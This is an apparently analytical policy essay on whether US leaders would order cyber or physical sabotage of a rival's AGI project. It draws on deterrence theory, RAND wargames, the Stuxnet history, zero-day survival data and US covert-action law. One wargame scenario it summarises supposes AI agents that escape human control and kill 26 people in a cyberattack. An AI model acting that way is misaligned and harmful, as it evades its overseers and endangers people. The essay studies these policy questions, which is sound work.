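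If leaders formed their beliefs mainly from intelligence briefings, the agencies would regain their influence. But Mueller, who urges Washington not to oversell AGI's military potential while its rivals feel insecure, concedes that companies and individuals who want to attract investment shape opinion more than the government does. AI companies may therefore act like the German military's spokesmen before 1914, who, according to Van Evera, spread beliefs that suited their own organisation. The companies have no war plans, though, so a president they had frightened would still have to ask the agencies what to do.

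### Denial, punishment and reassurance

Leaders decide whether to attack by comparing an attack with the alternative, so Mueller sorts the ways to avert one by which part of the comparison they change. A state can make an attack on its AI look likely to fail, make its consequences look too severe, or make holding off look better. Deterrence theorists call these denial, punishment and positive inducements. Mueller also calls the last one reassurance.

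Denial means guarding data centres, hiding them, strengthening them against damage, and keeping enough spare capacity elsewhere to recover. The defender pays for all of this in advance and may slow its own AI work. Partial protection may achieve little, because the attacker can target whatever remains exposed. Some attacks are so cheap that a leader might try them with only a small chance of success. A leader learns whether a target is too well protected mainly from the agencies that would attack it, so an overconfident cyber command could persuade the leader to attack despite good defences.

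Mueller also counts attacks on the rival's offensive forces as protection against preventive attack, because they reduce the rival's ability to strike. Such protection can therefore itself be a preventive attack, which he says could trigger a major war.

Punishment relies on the threat of retaliation. Mueller doubts that threatening to damage the attacker's own AI would be enough, since a state losing the race might gladly give up a weaker project to cripple a stronger one. A threat of more severe retaliation is harder to believe. Nuclear weapons probably discourage a large missile attack on American or Chinese data centres, but nobody would expect a nuclear reply to a few corrupted files. An explicit red line makes a threat more credible, but it also lets the rival safely do anything short of crossing it.

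Threats of punishment do little to deter a leader who expects an attack to stay secret, so covert sabotage, in which intelligence agencies specialise, is especially hard to prevent with such threats. Mueller thinks the attacks that are easiest to hide may also do the least damage. He advises leaders against trying them on a serious adversary unless they are confident that the attack is worthwhile and are prepared for the consequences of exposure.

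Reassurance is meant to make the outcome of not attacking more acceptable to a rival's leaders. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a case where it was absent. Japan's leaders began a disastrous war because they were desperate about the alternative, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling much the same if they were about to lose the race to AGI decisively. The United States could offer joint projects between American and Chinese companies, or be more open about its aims. It could even leave its own AI facilities open to attack, an idea from Hendrycks and colleagues, so that China knew it could respond if the United States misused its lead.

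Promises are easy to break, so Mueller expects rewards to work best when they are ongoing and stop if the other side misbehaves. He also notes that a state's reputation changes slowly. A president who had spent years promising to win the AI race whatever it took could not reassure Beijing with one phone call.

These approaches partly conflict. A state can't thoroughly protect its data centres and leave them exposed as a reassurance, and sharing technology with a rival may help the rival attack. Mueller prefers measures that interfere little with the other approaches, such as spare capacity and better ways to trace an attack to its source.

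Mueller is fairly optimistic overall, because wars between states are rare and leaders usually avoid gambles they recognise as large. When major wars happen, he blames them largely on clever leaders who had reasonably good information and still chose badly. If he is right about that, better intelligence on a rival AI project would help less than many people hope.

### The Day After AGI exercises

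No president has yet faced this decision, but RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises rehearse something like it. They simulate the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials that debates a crisis and recommends a course to the president. Ten to 16 players meet for two hours, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players receive a briefing on a crisis, discuss options that their fictional staffs have prepared, and then receive an update in which the crisis has usually worsened. By October 2025, according to RAND's Rich Girven, his team had run the exercises 52 times with nine scenarios. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

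The scenario closest to a decision about sabotage is Two Moonshots, which *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes after six runs. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has already crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

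The players had to judge whether these technical claims were true, and they disagreed about what would follow if China reached AGI first. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity recommended countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. Predd and colleagues found that players who expected a lasting advantage for the first state to reach AGI took more seriously the options that could destabilise relations with China. They called for a more aggressive response, which would have required "short-circuiting" the government's usual procedures.

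This is good evidence for Mueller's claim about beliefs, because people who had read the same intelligence wanted different policies depending on what they thought AGI was and how much time they thought they had. It is weaker evidence that leaders would order sabotage, because a government can also counter a rival's progress with export controls, or speed up its own companies with money and electricity, which many players wanted.

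The preference for a shortcut would also increase the agencies' influence. A president who skipped the kind of review that delayed Operation Glowing Symphony would hear less from the officials most likely to object. The president would then hear almost entirely from the agency proposing the attack, even though the White House had demanded speed.

In another scenario, Robot Insurgency, the players' choices depended heavily on intelligence. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs in which a huge cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knows who is responsible. Players said that if China had done it, the attack would be an act of war, and they would want to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If an AI system had escaped human control, they would need China's help to shut down networks before it spread, and they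 could not easily do both. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed them towards aggressive and preventive action.

The second turn revealed that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. If an intelligence agency had blamed China in the first week of a real crisis, it could have led the government towards a confrontation with the country whose help it would soon need. A leader's beliefs about AI would not have prevented that mistake.

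Exercises like these have well-known limits. Players know that nobody will die and that no voter will punish them. RAND asks only for light role-play, so a player assigned the role of defence secretary need not argue as a defence secretary would. Smith and colleagues report that only 17 of the 50 players in the four runs of Robot Insurgency were current or former government officials. The others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND sought out people who knew about AI policy or had shown an interest in it, and they may take AGI more seriously than a typical cabinet would. Some of the funding comes from donors who have long worried about AI, including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, though RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

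RAND Europe has run exercises with a group closer to a real cabinet. At each of three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). But the sessions dealt with AI safety and misuse, not with whether to stop another state's project.

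RAND also writes the intelligence reports and the options that the players discuss. In a real crisis the agencies would write most of this material, and they might leave out the mild option or describe the aggressive one too favourably. The exercises therefore cannot test whether planners would narrow a president's choices, as the general staffs did in 1914. Girven describes their aim as "not prediction but preparedness", and they can still show which questions officials would ask and which beliefs divide them once everyone has the same briefing.

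### Why civilians defer to officers

A president with firm beliefs and independent advisers may still end up doing what the military wants. In *Principals with Agency*, Alice Hunt Friend, a former Pentagon official, and Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, found that civilians deferred to the military on special operations, where it had a near monopoly of knowledge, and also on cyber operations and nuclear policy, where it did not. This counts against the common explanation that civilians defer because officers control the information. If that were the reason, civilians should hold out more often when they have experts of their own.

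The special operations case went as the common explanation predicts. Special forces suffered 68 percent of the American deaths in action in the 1983 invasion of Grenada. Serving and retired members of those forces then persuaded Congress to give them their own command, over the objections of the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, had few sources on what special forces could do other than the forces themselves, and he came to see them much as they saw themselves, as hunters of terrorists.

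Civilians knew far more about computer networks. George W. Bush's 2003 strategy for cyberspace concentrated on protecting them and put the civilian Department of Homeland Security in the lead. In 2006 the Joint Staff described cyberspace as a place to fight and stressed the benefits of attack. During Obama's first term the Justice Department, the State Department and the CIA reportedly resisted military action in cyberspace, yet his administration came to accept offensive operations. Friend and Weiner think this happened partly because officials treated defence and attack as separate subjects. Civilian experts kept their authority over protecting networks, while the military became the recognised authority on attacking them, and secrecy kept most other people out of the discussion about attacks.

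The same split could happen with AI. A president might ask company engineers how fast a Chinese laboratory is progressing, but treat disabling it as a secret military matter outside their expertise. Nobody involved in that decision would then know how quickly the laboratory could recover. Still, the cyber case is weak evidence of deference, because most of the debate over Stuxnet is secret and presidents had their own reasons for wanting to delay Iran's nuclear programme.

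Nuclear policy offers better evidence. Obama came to office wanting to reduce America's reliance on nuclear weapons, and in 2011 he ordered a review of how the military would use them. The military eventually found that it could cover all the necessary targets with fewer warheads than the latest treaty with Russia allowed. But the service chiefs said they would publicly endorse cuts only if Russia made similar ones. Obama left the arsenal as it was. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, whose research Friend and Weiner use, Obama feared losing the chiefs' support for other policies.

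In 2016 Obama also considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first, and again held back. Civilians, too, stopped him from getting the policy he wanted. His secretaries of defense, energy and state all opposed the promise, while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs played only a minor part in the decisive meeting.

Friend and Weiner conclude that presidents choose to defer to the military, and they suspect the main reason is political. The public trusts the military, so a president who follows its advice can share the blame if things go badly instead of facing it alone. They acknowledge that their cases rule out a lack of expertise as the full explanation but do not prove the political one. All their cases also end in deference, so the study cannot show how often presidents overrule officers.

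In the nuclear case, Obama had his own experts, an analysis that supported him and the legal power to decide, so it is hard to call civilians helpless. But he still did not get the policy he wanted, which is a reason not to take much comfort in civilian control. A second opinion from AI engineers would help a president understand an agency's claims, but rejecting those claims would still hurt the president politically.

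The political risk to a president depends on what the officers advise. If Cyber Command pressed for an attack and the president refused, opponents could say after a Chinese success that the president had ignored the generals. If Cyber Command advised waiting, a president would be safer politically waiting than attacking. Political leaders would have the most freedom when the agencies disagreed, because they could then find official support for either course. The CIA's advice might also protect a president less than a general's would, because the explanation rests on the public's trust in people in uniform.

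### What a leader could do instead

A president who wanted neither to attack nor to do nothing would need other options, and most take time to prepare. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces, so that it can avoid disaster whoever is ahead. In the earlier calculation, this would reduce *L*, the harm from losing the race, and so raise the probability at which an attack made sense. But a president could not put such defences in place in the week that a warning arrived.

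Talking to the rival is quicker. Axios reported that on 25 September 2026, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. A Chinese statement the following day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune. Mueller had recommended such talks a year earlier as a small way to make the existing situation more tolerable to both governments.

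The incident channel would be most useful in a crisis like Robot Insurgency. An American president could ask whether Beijing had ordered an attack or was suffering from the same runaway system, and could compare the answer with what the agencies said. Beijing might lie, but the Americans could still check an offer to shut down particular machines. A secret project would be harder to discuss, because a government close to a decisive AI system would have strong reasons to deny it, and an honest denial would be hard to prove. A president could not rely on the dialogue in place of a sabotage option until it produced some means of verification.

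Somebody also has to work out these alternatives in as much detail as the attack. If the agencies rehearse intervention, as the CNAS report recommends, while nobody rehearses a demand for inspections or an offer of a joint pause, the president will receive one finished plan and several vague suggestions. Obama's staff met this problem in a review of the war in Afghanistan, when the military offered several options but made only the one it preferred look suitable. For the nuclear review, they instead gave the military specific numbers of weapons and asked what each number would mean for its targets. A president could do the same with a rival AI project by describing a milder course and requiring the agencies to say what it would take.

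## Whether waiting would cost the option to act

A president who asks for a milder plan, or for a month to talk to the rival, delays action. Joffre told the French cabinet in 1914 that France would lose territory with each day of delay, and a cyber command could similarly warn that it might lose its access to the rival's laboratory by next month. If access is usually lost that quickly, even a cautious agency would have to recommend acting while it still could. But if access usually lasts for years, a president can wait, and officers who urge haste should have to explain why this case is different.

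Two American programmes against Iran show what it takes to build a sabotage option and keep it ready.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the name security researchers gave to an operation that the Americans running it called Olympic Games. It targeted Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Sanger (2012) reconstructed the operation's history in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* from 18 months of interviews with American, European and Israeli officials who spoke anonymously. Within days, the Washington Post published a separate account that also credited American and Israeli experts, according to *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (Small Wars Journal, 2012).

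By 2006 George W. Bush had few good ways to stop Iran from enriching uranium. European allies disagreed about sanctions, and his false claims about Iraqi weapons had damaged his credibility. Vice President Dick Cheney urged him to consider a military strike, but the administration concluded after reviewing the idea that bombing would inflame the region and might not work. The CIA had been slipping faulty parts into Iran's supplies for years, with little effect. General James Cartwright, who had set up a small cyber unit inside Strategic Command, then joined intelligence officials in proposing a cyber attack on the machinery at Iran's enrichment plant. They presented it as a milder option than an air strike. Bush was sceptical but approved it.

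The first damage came about two years later. The agencies spent months learning how the controls at the Natanz plant worked before the NSA and Israel's Unit 8200 wrote the malware. Israel knew a great deal about the plant, and Washington hoped that taking part would persuade the Israelis not to bomb it. The Americans tested the malware on centrifuges of the same type, which Libya had surrendered in 2003. They divided the tests among several Energy Department laboratories so that even trusted staff would not guess the purpose.

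Iran's centrifuges began to fail in 2008, and its engineers did not know why. The damage was still small when Bush left office, and he urged Barack Obama to keep the operation going. Obama did, receiving updates every few weeks and approving each further step. In the summer of 2010 the malware escaped from Natanz and spread around the world. Obama asked his advisers whether to shut the operation down. They could not tell him how much Iran had learned, and he let the operation continue. Within weeks a new version disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then running.

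Internal estimates in the Obama administration put the delay to Iran's programme at 18 months to two years, while Slayton's figure is less than three months. Sanger found experts inside and outside the government who doubted the official estimate. Two of the world's best cyber agencies had worked on the operation for four years, and nobody could confidently measure the delay it caused afterwards.

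The officials in this account felt short of time because Iran was making progress and Israel, an ally, was impatient, not because they feared losing access. Obama told aides that if Olympic Games failed, there would be no time left for sanctions and diplomacy, and that Israel might attack. The operation continued for a few weeks after its malware was exposed, though a rival that understood the code sooner could have cut off access.

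### Nitro Zeus and the plan for Fordow

Nitro Zeus, the plan for cyberattacks on Iran if war broke out, was much larger. It began under Bush and grew in 2009 and 2010, when Obama asked General John Allen at Central Command for a detailed military plan. Obama's aides thought the president had no credible plan at the time. White House officials also feared that Israel would strike Iran and draw the United States into the fighting.

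*US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict* (Mazetti and Sanger, 2016) describes a division of labour that still broadly exists. Cyber Command would have carried out the attack, but the NSA's Tailored Access Operations unit had to get into a vast number of Iranian networks and stay there. The planning cost tens of millions of dollars. Officers update most American contingency plans every few years. A plan that depends on access to an adversary's networks needs far more attention, because the planners may lose access to any of them when the adversary replaces equipment or rewrites software.

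The government shelved Nitro Zeus after Iran carried out its side of the 2015 nuclear agreement. By then American officials had been working on the plan for at least five years, while diplomats negotiated. It was meant to give Obama an alternative to full-scale war if Iran attacked the United States or its allies. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that planning widens a leader's choices. But the plan was for a war that had already started, so no officer had to tell Obama in peacetime that he would lose the option unless he used it.

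American intelligence agencies prepared a narrower covert operation against Fordow, the enrichment plant inside a mountain, and again timed their work to what Iran was building. They seem to have started around September 2009, when Obama and other leaders revealed the plant, and they sped up in 2012 and 2013 as Iran installed more than 3,000 centrifuges there. They set the work aside once Iran slowed its enrichment during the talks.

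Obama could pause Olympic Games between steps, make the next attack bolder or stop altogether, which gave him much more control than the Kaiser had on 1 August. But Obama could not have turned the malware on a different kind of plant, because its makers had designed it for particular machines. *Expanding Tactical Cyber Operations for Information-Age Warfare*, a 2026 conference paper, lists the same limits on custom-built cyber tools generally: they need access, fit one target and are hard to reuse. Nitro Zeus's planners also warned that a power grid is easier to switch off than to restart, so a president could choose a smaller attack beforehand but could not easily undo a large one.

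A rival AI project would probably change faster than a centrifuge plant. If the laboratory moved its main work to a new data centre, an option prepared for the president over two years might no longer have a target.

### How long an undisclosed flaw lasts

Intruders often enter a network through a flaw in its software. A flaw for which the maker has released no fix is called a zero-day vulnerability. Intruders need these flaws most against organisations that install fixes promptly, as a well-run AI laboratory would. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, measured how long these flaws stay secret. A private research group, code-named BUSBY in the study, supplied records from 2002 to 2016 on more than 200 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw.

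Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so averaging the lifespans of only those already exposed would have given too low a figure. Ablon and Bogart instead used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. For the 127 exploits with suitable records, they estimated an average life of 6.9 years after discovery, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84 years. Half lasted at least 5.07 years, but a quarter lasted no more than 1.51 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the stockpile.

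The average of 6.9 years comes from a model that assumes a constant risk of exposure. Under that model, a quarter of the flaws would be exposed in about two years. This is a fair approximation, though the real flaws were exposed somewhat faster at the start. Flaws that BUSBY had bought from others lasted about 1.4 years on average, but there were only a few of them.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the collection is small and perhaps unusual. The collection records when flaws became public, but a spy agency would also want to know when a rival had secretly found one. Access also doesn't depend only on the flaw, since an intruder who has already entered may stay after the maker fixes it, or may lose the foothold because the owner replaces a machine. No public study measures how long intelligence agencies keep their footholds, so the RAND figure is a substitute for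 the number a president would need.

### Whether AI is shortening these lives

The RAND data end before AI systems could search for flaws. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), dates the first discovery of an unknown flaw by an AI model to 2024. Reports through most of 2025 counted such discoveries in single or double digits. In early 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found more than 500 in open-source software. The company says its later model Mythos has found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

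Such searches could presumably expose the software flaws that an agency keeps secret. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief predicts that companies and governments will find and fix flaws that states have held for years, and that states will lose intelligence sources. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, expects defenders to benefit in the long run, after a difficult 2026 and 2027 in which fixes reach users slowly. He reasons that human researchers have found only a few of the flaws in a program, while AI may find nearly all of them. If defenders did find them all, he concludes, attackers would have no zero-days left.

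The evidence so far is weaker than the predictions. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studied Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme that gives selected companies access to Mythos for defensive work. The companies found many dormant flaws, but attackers had not been using those flaws, and they exploited as many zero-days in the companies' products as before. The study covers only the programme's first six months, April to September 2026. Attackers had developed most of the zero-days they used in that period before the programme began, and there were only about four a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect. A shorter life for secret flaws is plausible, but nobody has yet measured one.

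For an agency waiting with an operation ready, what matters is how long a flaw stays secret. A statistic often cited in this debate instead measures the time from a flaw's disclosure to its first use by attackers. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces data in which the median fell to zero in 2025, partly because times are recorded in whole days.

### A crisis of four weeks

Suppose a president wants to wait four weeks before deciding. Let *L* be the average life of an access in years (not the harm from losing the race, as earlier), and *T* the length of the crisis in years. If the risk of loss is constant, the chance of losing one access during the crisis is

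1 − e^(−*T*/*L*).

At the RAND average life of 6.9 years, the chance of losing an access during a four-week wait is about 1 percent. If AI had cut the average life to one year, the chance would be about 7 percent. An operation that needs three independent accesses fails if it loses any one of them, which raises the chance to about 3 percent in the first case and 21 percent in the second.

On these numbers, a president has little reason to hurry. A 7 percent risk of losing access during the wait would reduce a 50 percent chance of success to about 46 percent. In the earlier calculation, that would raise the threshold for attacking only from 10 percent to about 11 percent. Better intelligence on the rival, gathered over those four weeks, would usually be worth far more than this small loss.

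The constant-risk model also implies that a foothold the agency has held for five years is no closer to its end than a new one. An officer therefore cannot use the foothold's age to argue that the agency will soon lose it. A real deadline needs a specific cause, such as the laboratory's plan to replace its servers next month.

But a crisis could change the risk. A government that expects sabotage will search its networks, disconnect machines, question employees and postpone supplier visits. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that AI increasingly gives defenders the advantage in detecting intruders, which would make such a search more effective. If the alert multiplied the monthly risk by ten, a figure chosen only for illustration, the results would be very different.

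| Chance of losing the operation within four weeks | Average life 6.9 years | Average life 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| One access, normal risk | 1% | 7% |
| Three accesses, all needed, normal risk | 3% | 21% |
| One access, ten times the risk | 11% | 54% |
| Three accesses, all needed, ten times the risk | 28% | 90% |

In the worst case, an attack that had a 50 percent chance of success at the start of the month would have about a 5 percent chance by the end. If the stakes were unchanged, the attack would then be worthwhile only if the president was almost certain that the rival was about to win. An officer who warned of this would be giving sound advice.

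Spare accesses help a great deal in normal times. If any one of three is enough, the chance of losing all three in four weeks is about 0.04 percent, even if each lasts only a year on average. Ablon and Bogart also think a few backups may be enough. At ten times the rate of loss, the chance of losing all three rises to about 15 percent, and that still assumes the losses are independent. In a real search, defenders might find one intruder, recognise the same methods elsewhere and expose the others within days.

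The president could bring on the alert by asking Beijing for inspections or a joint pause. The request would show Chinese officials that Washington was worried about a particular laboratory, and they would have good reason to check it for spies. Officers could therefore fairly argue that the president should act before opening talks. Germany's plan to seize Liège left similarly little time for diplomacy in 1914.

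### Replacing a lost access

The harm from losing access also depends on how long it would take to replace. The president loses little by waiting if new access takes two weeks, but if it takes two years, as building Olympic Games did, the loss may end the cyber option for the whole crisis.

Writing an exploit usually takes less time than getting close to a guarded target and learning how it works, which the agencies had to do first at Natanz. According to Ablon and Bogart, BUSBY's researchers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, although finding a suitable flaw generally took longer.

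Michael Sulmeyer, who was the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy under Joe Biden, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) that people have long called cyber weapons strategic, meaning that they have broad and sustained effects, but that states have nearly always used them tactically. He blames three obstacles: attackers cannot confidently predict what an operation will do, complicated secrecy rules get in their way, and they have too few experts to run sophisticated attacks on a large scale.

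Recent wars fit this description. Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion, as the attackers used up what they had prepared, according to research by Jon Bateman that Just Security cites. In the 2026 American and Israeli campaign against Iran, ICT, an Israeli research institute, found that cyber operations supported the physical strikes rather than forming a separate strategic effort.

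Sulmeyer expects AI to ease all three obstacles, especially the shortage of experts. AI agents that can carry out much of an operation themselves would let a cyber command prepare more targets and recover faster when it lost one. There is some early evidence for this. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that AI available by April 2026 put offensive tasks within reach of people without special training, whereas participants in an earlier RAND study had struggled even with AI assistance. Test exercises are much easier than breaking into a guarded laboratory, though, and AI agents would not provide an employee willing to carry a device inside.

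More experts, human or artificial, could therefore make waiting safer by giving planners several replaceable options instead of a single fragile one. The extra experts would do less to reduce uncertainty about an attack's effects, which was still unresolved for Stuxnet years afterwards. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) goes further than Sulmeyer and argues that AI-enabled cyber operations can rival physical weapons. If planners came to believe that, they might promise a president more from an early attack than they could deliver.

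### Three clocks

An official who says that time is running out may mean that the agency is about to lose its access, that the rival is about to finish its system, or that the rival is about to protect or scatter its facilities so well that an attack would fail. Each of these situations calls for a different response.

A rival's progress toward its goal is a reason for preventive action, like the growth of the Russian army that frightened Moltke before 1914. Such progress usually takes months or years. The reason to act can also weaken, as it did when Iran slowed its enrichment and the Americans dropped the Fordow plan. An AI project's progress could be much less steady, because a breakthrough might suddenly bring it closer to its goal, and outsiders would struggle to see either a breakthrough or a pause.

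Hardening was already a problem at Fordow, where Mazzetti and Sanger could not establish how American spies intended to get the malware inside. Burying a data centre or building a second one takes years, so hardening is normally slow as well. But a rival could copy a finished model to other sites in hours or days. A state that wanted to destroy the model might therefore have to act before the rival's first warning, while a state that wanted to delay further training could still attack the large computing sites weeks later.

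Access to a rival's networks is the closest parallel to the railway timetable, but only once the rival is on alert. In normal times the access decays slowly, and the agency can replace some of what it loses. In a crisis, each side's precautions would shorten the time the other thought it had, as mobilisation did in 1914. If Chinese officials searched their networks, American officials might take it as preparation for a final push and attack while they still could. Officers might also ask for authority to act without returning to the president, arguing that the access could vanish during a meeting.

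Even then, the comparison with the railways has a limit. A general staff that mobilised late expected to lose territory and perhaps the war, but a cyber command that loses its access loses only one way of delaying the rival. The president can still negotiate, speed up American work, strengthen American defences or, at far greater risk, order a physical strike. Losing access would be as grave as defeat only if the rival was close to a decisive system and nothing else could stop it, and each of those claims needs its own evidence.

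Only the agency that holds the access knows how secure it is, so the president should ask the agency what will end that access and when. A general warning that access never lasts deserves much less weight than a specific answer, since half the flaws in the RAND data stayed secret for more than five years.

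## What civilian oversight exists

An agency can tell the president exactly when its access will end and still be wrong about whether the operation is worth doing. Someone outside the agency needs the authority to question it and to reject the operation if the answers are poor. In 1914 no German minister or parliamentary committee had that authority over the war plan. American officials and legislators have far more power, at least formally.

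Oversight involves three separate questions: who must approve an operation, who must be told about it, and who could judge or stop it. In the United States, Congress has many rights to be told about operations abroad but almost no right to refuse one in advance.

The American rules guard much better against agencies that want to attack than against a president who does. If officers want to strike early and the president is unsure, the need for a presidential signature is a serious obstacle. But a president who wants the attack will sign, and then only Congress or a reluctant official could prevent it.

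### Covert action

The strictest rules apply to covert action. Congress wrote most of them in 1991, after officials in Ronald Reagan's White House had secretly sold arms to Iran and sent some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. They are in section 3093 of title 50, the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. (The U.S. Code is the official collection of federal statutes.)

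Before a covert action begins, the president must determine in a written finding that it is necessary for identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. In an emergency the president can decide first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours. The finding must name every department that will play a significant part and disclose whether outsiders, such as a foreign intelligence service, will take part. It cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or any federal statute. No agency may spend money on a covert action without a finding, so the CIA's director could not alone approve the sabotage of a laboratory.

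The president normally sends the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" the president can restrict it to eight people: the senior member of each party on the two committees and the party leaders of the two chambers. The other committee members then receive a general description of the finding. Every 180 days the president must either show them the finding or explain again why they cannot see it.

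The president can also act without telling anyone in Congress beforehand. The law then requires an explanation and full information "in a timely fashion", but sets no fixed deadline. A president who feared a leak about an operation against a Chinese laboratory could wait until it was over to tell Congress.

These rules have become stricter. The Congressional Research Service (2019) cites observers who described earlier notices as oral, often cursory, and limited to a few senior members with one or two aides. Since 2010 the U.S. Code has required written notice. The president must also report any significant new step under an old finding, and must consider the risk of deaths, exposed sources and diplomatic damage when judging what is significant. A president who expanded an old finding about Chinese technology theft to permit disabling an AI project would therefore have to report the change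 to Congress.

The committees still have no veto, because under a neighbouring section of the U.S. Code an intelligence activity can begin without their approval. They can object in private, and Congress can cut off the money later, as it did in 1976 to a CIA programme that armed factions in Angola's civil war. Cutting off money works against a programme that lasts for years but does little against an operation that lasts a weekend, particularly as the CIA can draw on a contingency reserve after notifying the committees.

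The legal definition of covert action also excludes activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence. The NSA could therefore break into a rival AI laboratory and stay for years without a presidential finding, and by then it would have much of what it needed to sabotage the project. The congressional intelligence committees oversee espionage too, but they would see the intrusion as a source of intelligence, and nobody would have to ask them whether it should also become a means of attack.

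The other gap concerns allies. In 1990 Congress passed a version of the law that would have required a finding merely to ask a foreign government or a private citizen to carry out a covert action. President George H. W. Bush refused to sign it, mainly because of that requirement, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The current definition of covert action doesn't include it, so lawyers could argue over whether a president who only asked an ally to disable a laboratory would need a finding.

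### Military cyber operations

The legal definition of covert action also excludes traditional military activity, and lawyers disagreed for years about whether secret cyber operations by the armed forces fell under that exclusion. Congress settled most of the argument in 2018, when it specified that a clandestine military operation in cyberspace counts as traditional military activity under section 394 of title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Authorities concerning military cyber operations*).

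The president or the defense secretary must have authorised the operation, and it must meet one of several conditions. It can be part of a military plan that was approved in anticipation of hostilities or directed by either official, defend against attacks, or support information operations. The option of a plan directed by either official is broad enough to cover most things a defense secretary would want to do. Cyber Command could therefore secretly disable a foreign data centre without a finding, while the CIA would need one to cause the same damage.

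Section 394 also confirms that the military may operate in cyberspace where there is no fighting, including for "preparation of the environment", which probably covers placing footholds in advance. But it allows the military to act only "when appropriately authorized", so the authority for any particular operation has to come from somewhere else.

Congress has supplied some of that authority for responding to attacks. In 2018 it allowed operations against Russia, China, North Korea or Iran in response to an ongoing campaign of attacks, and in 2022 it added a similar provision that covers any foreign power attacking the government or critical infrastructure. Training an AI model is not such an attack, but a president might still cite Chinese intrusions into American power and communications networks to justify targeting an AI project. However, the 2022 provision requires the operation to deter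 or defend against the attacks themselves, and wrecking a laboratory would be hard to justify as a way to protect a power grid.

Congress hears about military operations later than it hears about covert ones. Section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code gives the defense secretary 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation" to notify the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses. The operation must be aimed at a terrorist organisation or at a country that American forces are not openly fighting. It must also involve either a medium or high risk of an outcome such as collateral damage, political retaliation or unintended detection, or a medium or high intelligence gain or loss. The last criterion means the statute accounts for the tradeoff between preserving an intelligence source and carrying out an operation.

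An attack on China's best AI laboratory would meet several of these conditions, but the Pentagon makes the risk assessments. The leading Chinese laboratories also belong to private companies, which Section 395 does not mention. It covers effects against "a country", including its armed forces and proxy forces. A Pentagon lawyer who wanted to avoid the notice could try to argue that the section does not cover a private laboratory.

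The argument might not keep an operation hidden from Congress for long. Section 396, the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for cyber weapons*, requires notice within 48 hours when the military uses a cyber capability that it has approved as a weapon. The secretary must also brief the defence committees every quarter on all military cyber operations. Timing is a bigger problem, because Section 395 counts the 48 hours from the operation but does not define when an operation has taken place if it slowly corrupts a laboratory's work for six months. Congress might first hear of such an operation in the quarterly briefing.

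These rules have changed little in recent years. Congress last amended section 394 in 2018 and section 395 in January 2021, and its 2023 change to the covert-action law corrected a single word. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), which reviews selected provisions of the latest annual defence law, mentions no change to any of these sections. It does mention a ban on spending money to change the powers of Cyber Command's commander. The ban lifts if the Pentagon meets certain conditions, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*.

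The House passed the next defence bill on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that Senate Democrats had already blocked debate on the Senate version, partly over the president's military actions against Iran.

### The War Powers Resolution

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Richard Nixon's veto in 1973. It requires a president who sends forces into hostilities, or into foreign territory equipped for combat, to report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must end the involvement within 60 days unless Congress authorises it, but may take up to 30 more days to withdraw forces safely.

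The War Powers Resolution would require the president to report an air strike on a data centre to Congress. Its 60-day limit on unauthorised hostilities would hardly matter, because the strike would be over by the next morning. If China retaliated and a war followed, Congress would be debating whether to withdraw from a conflict already under way.

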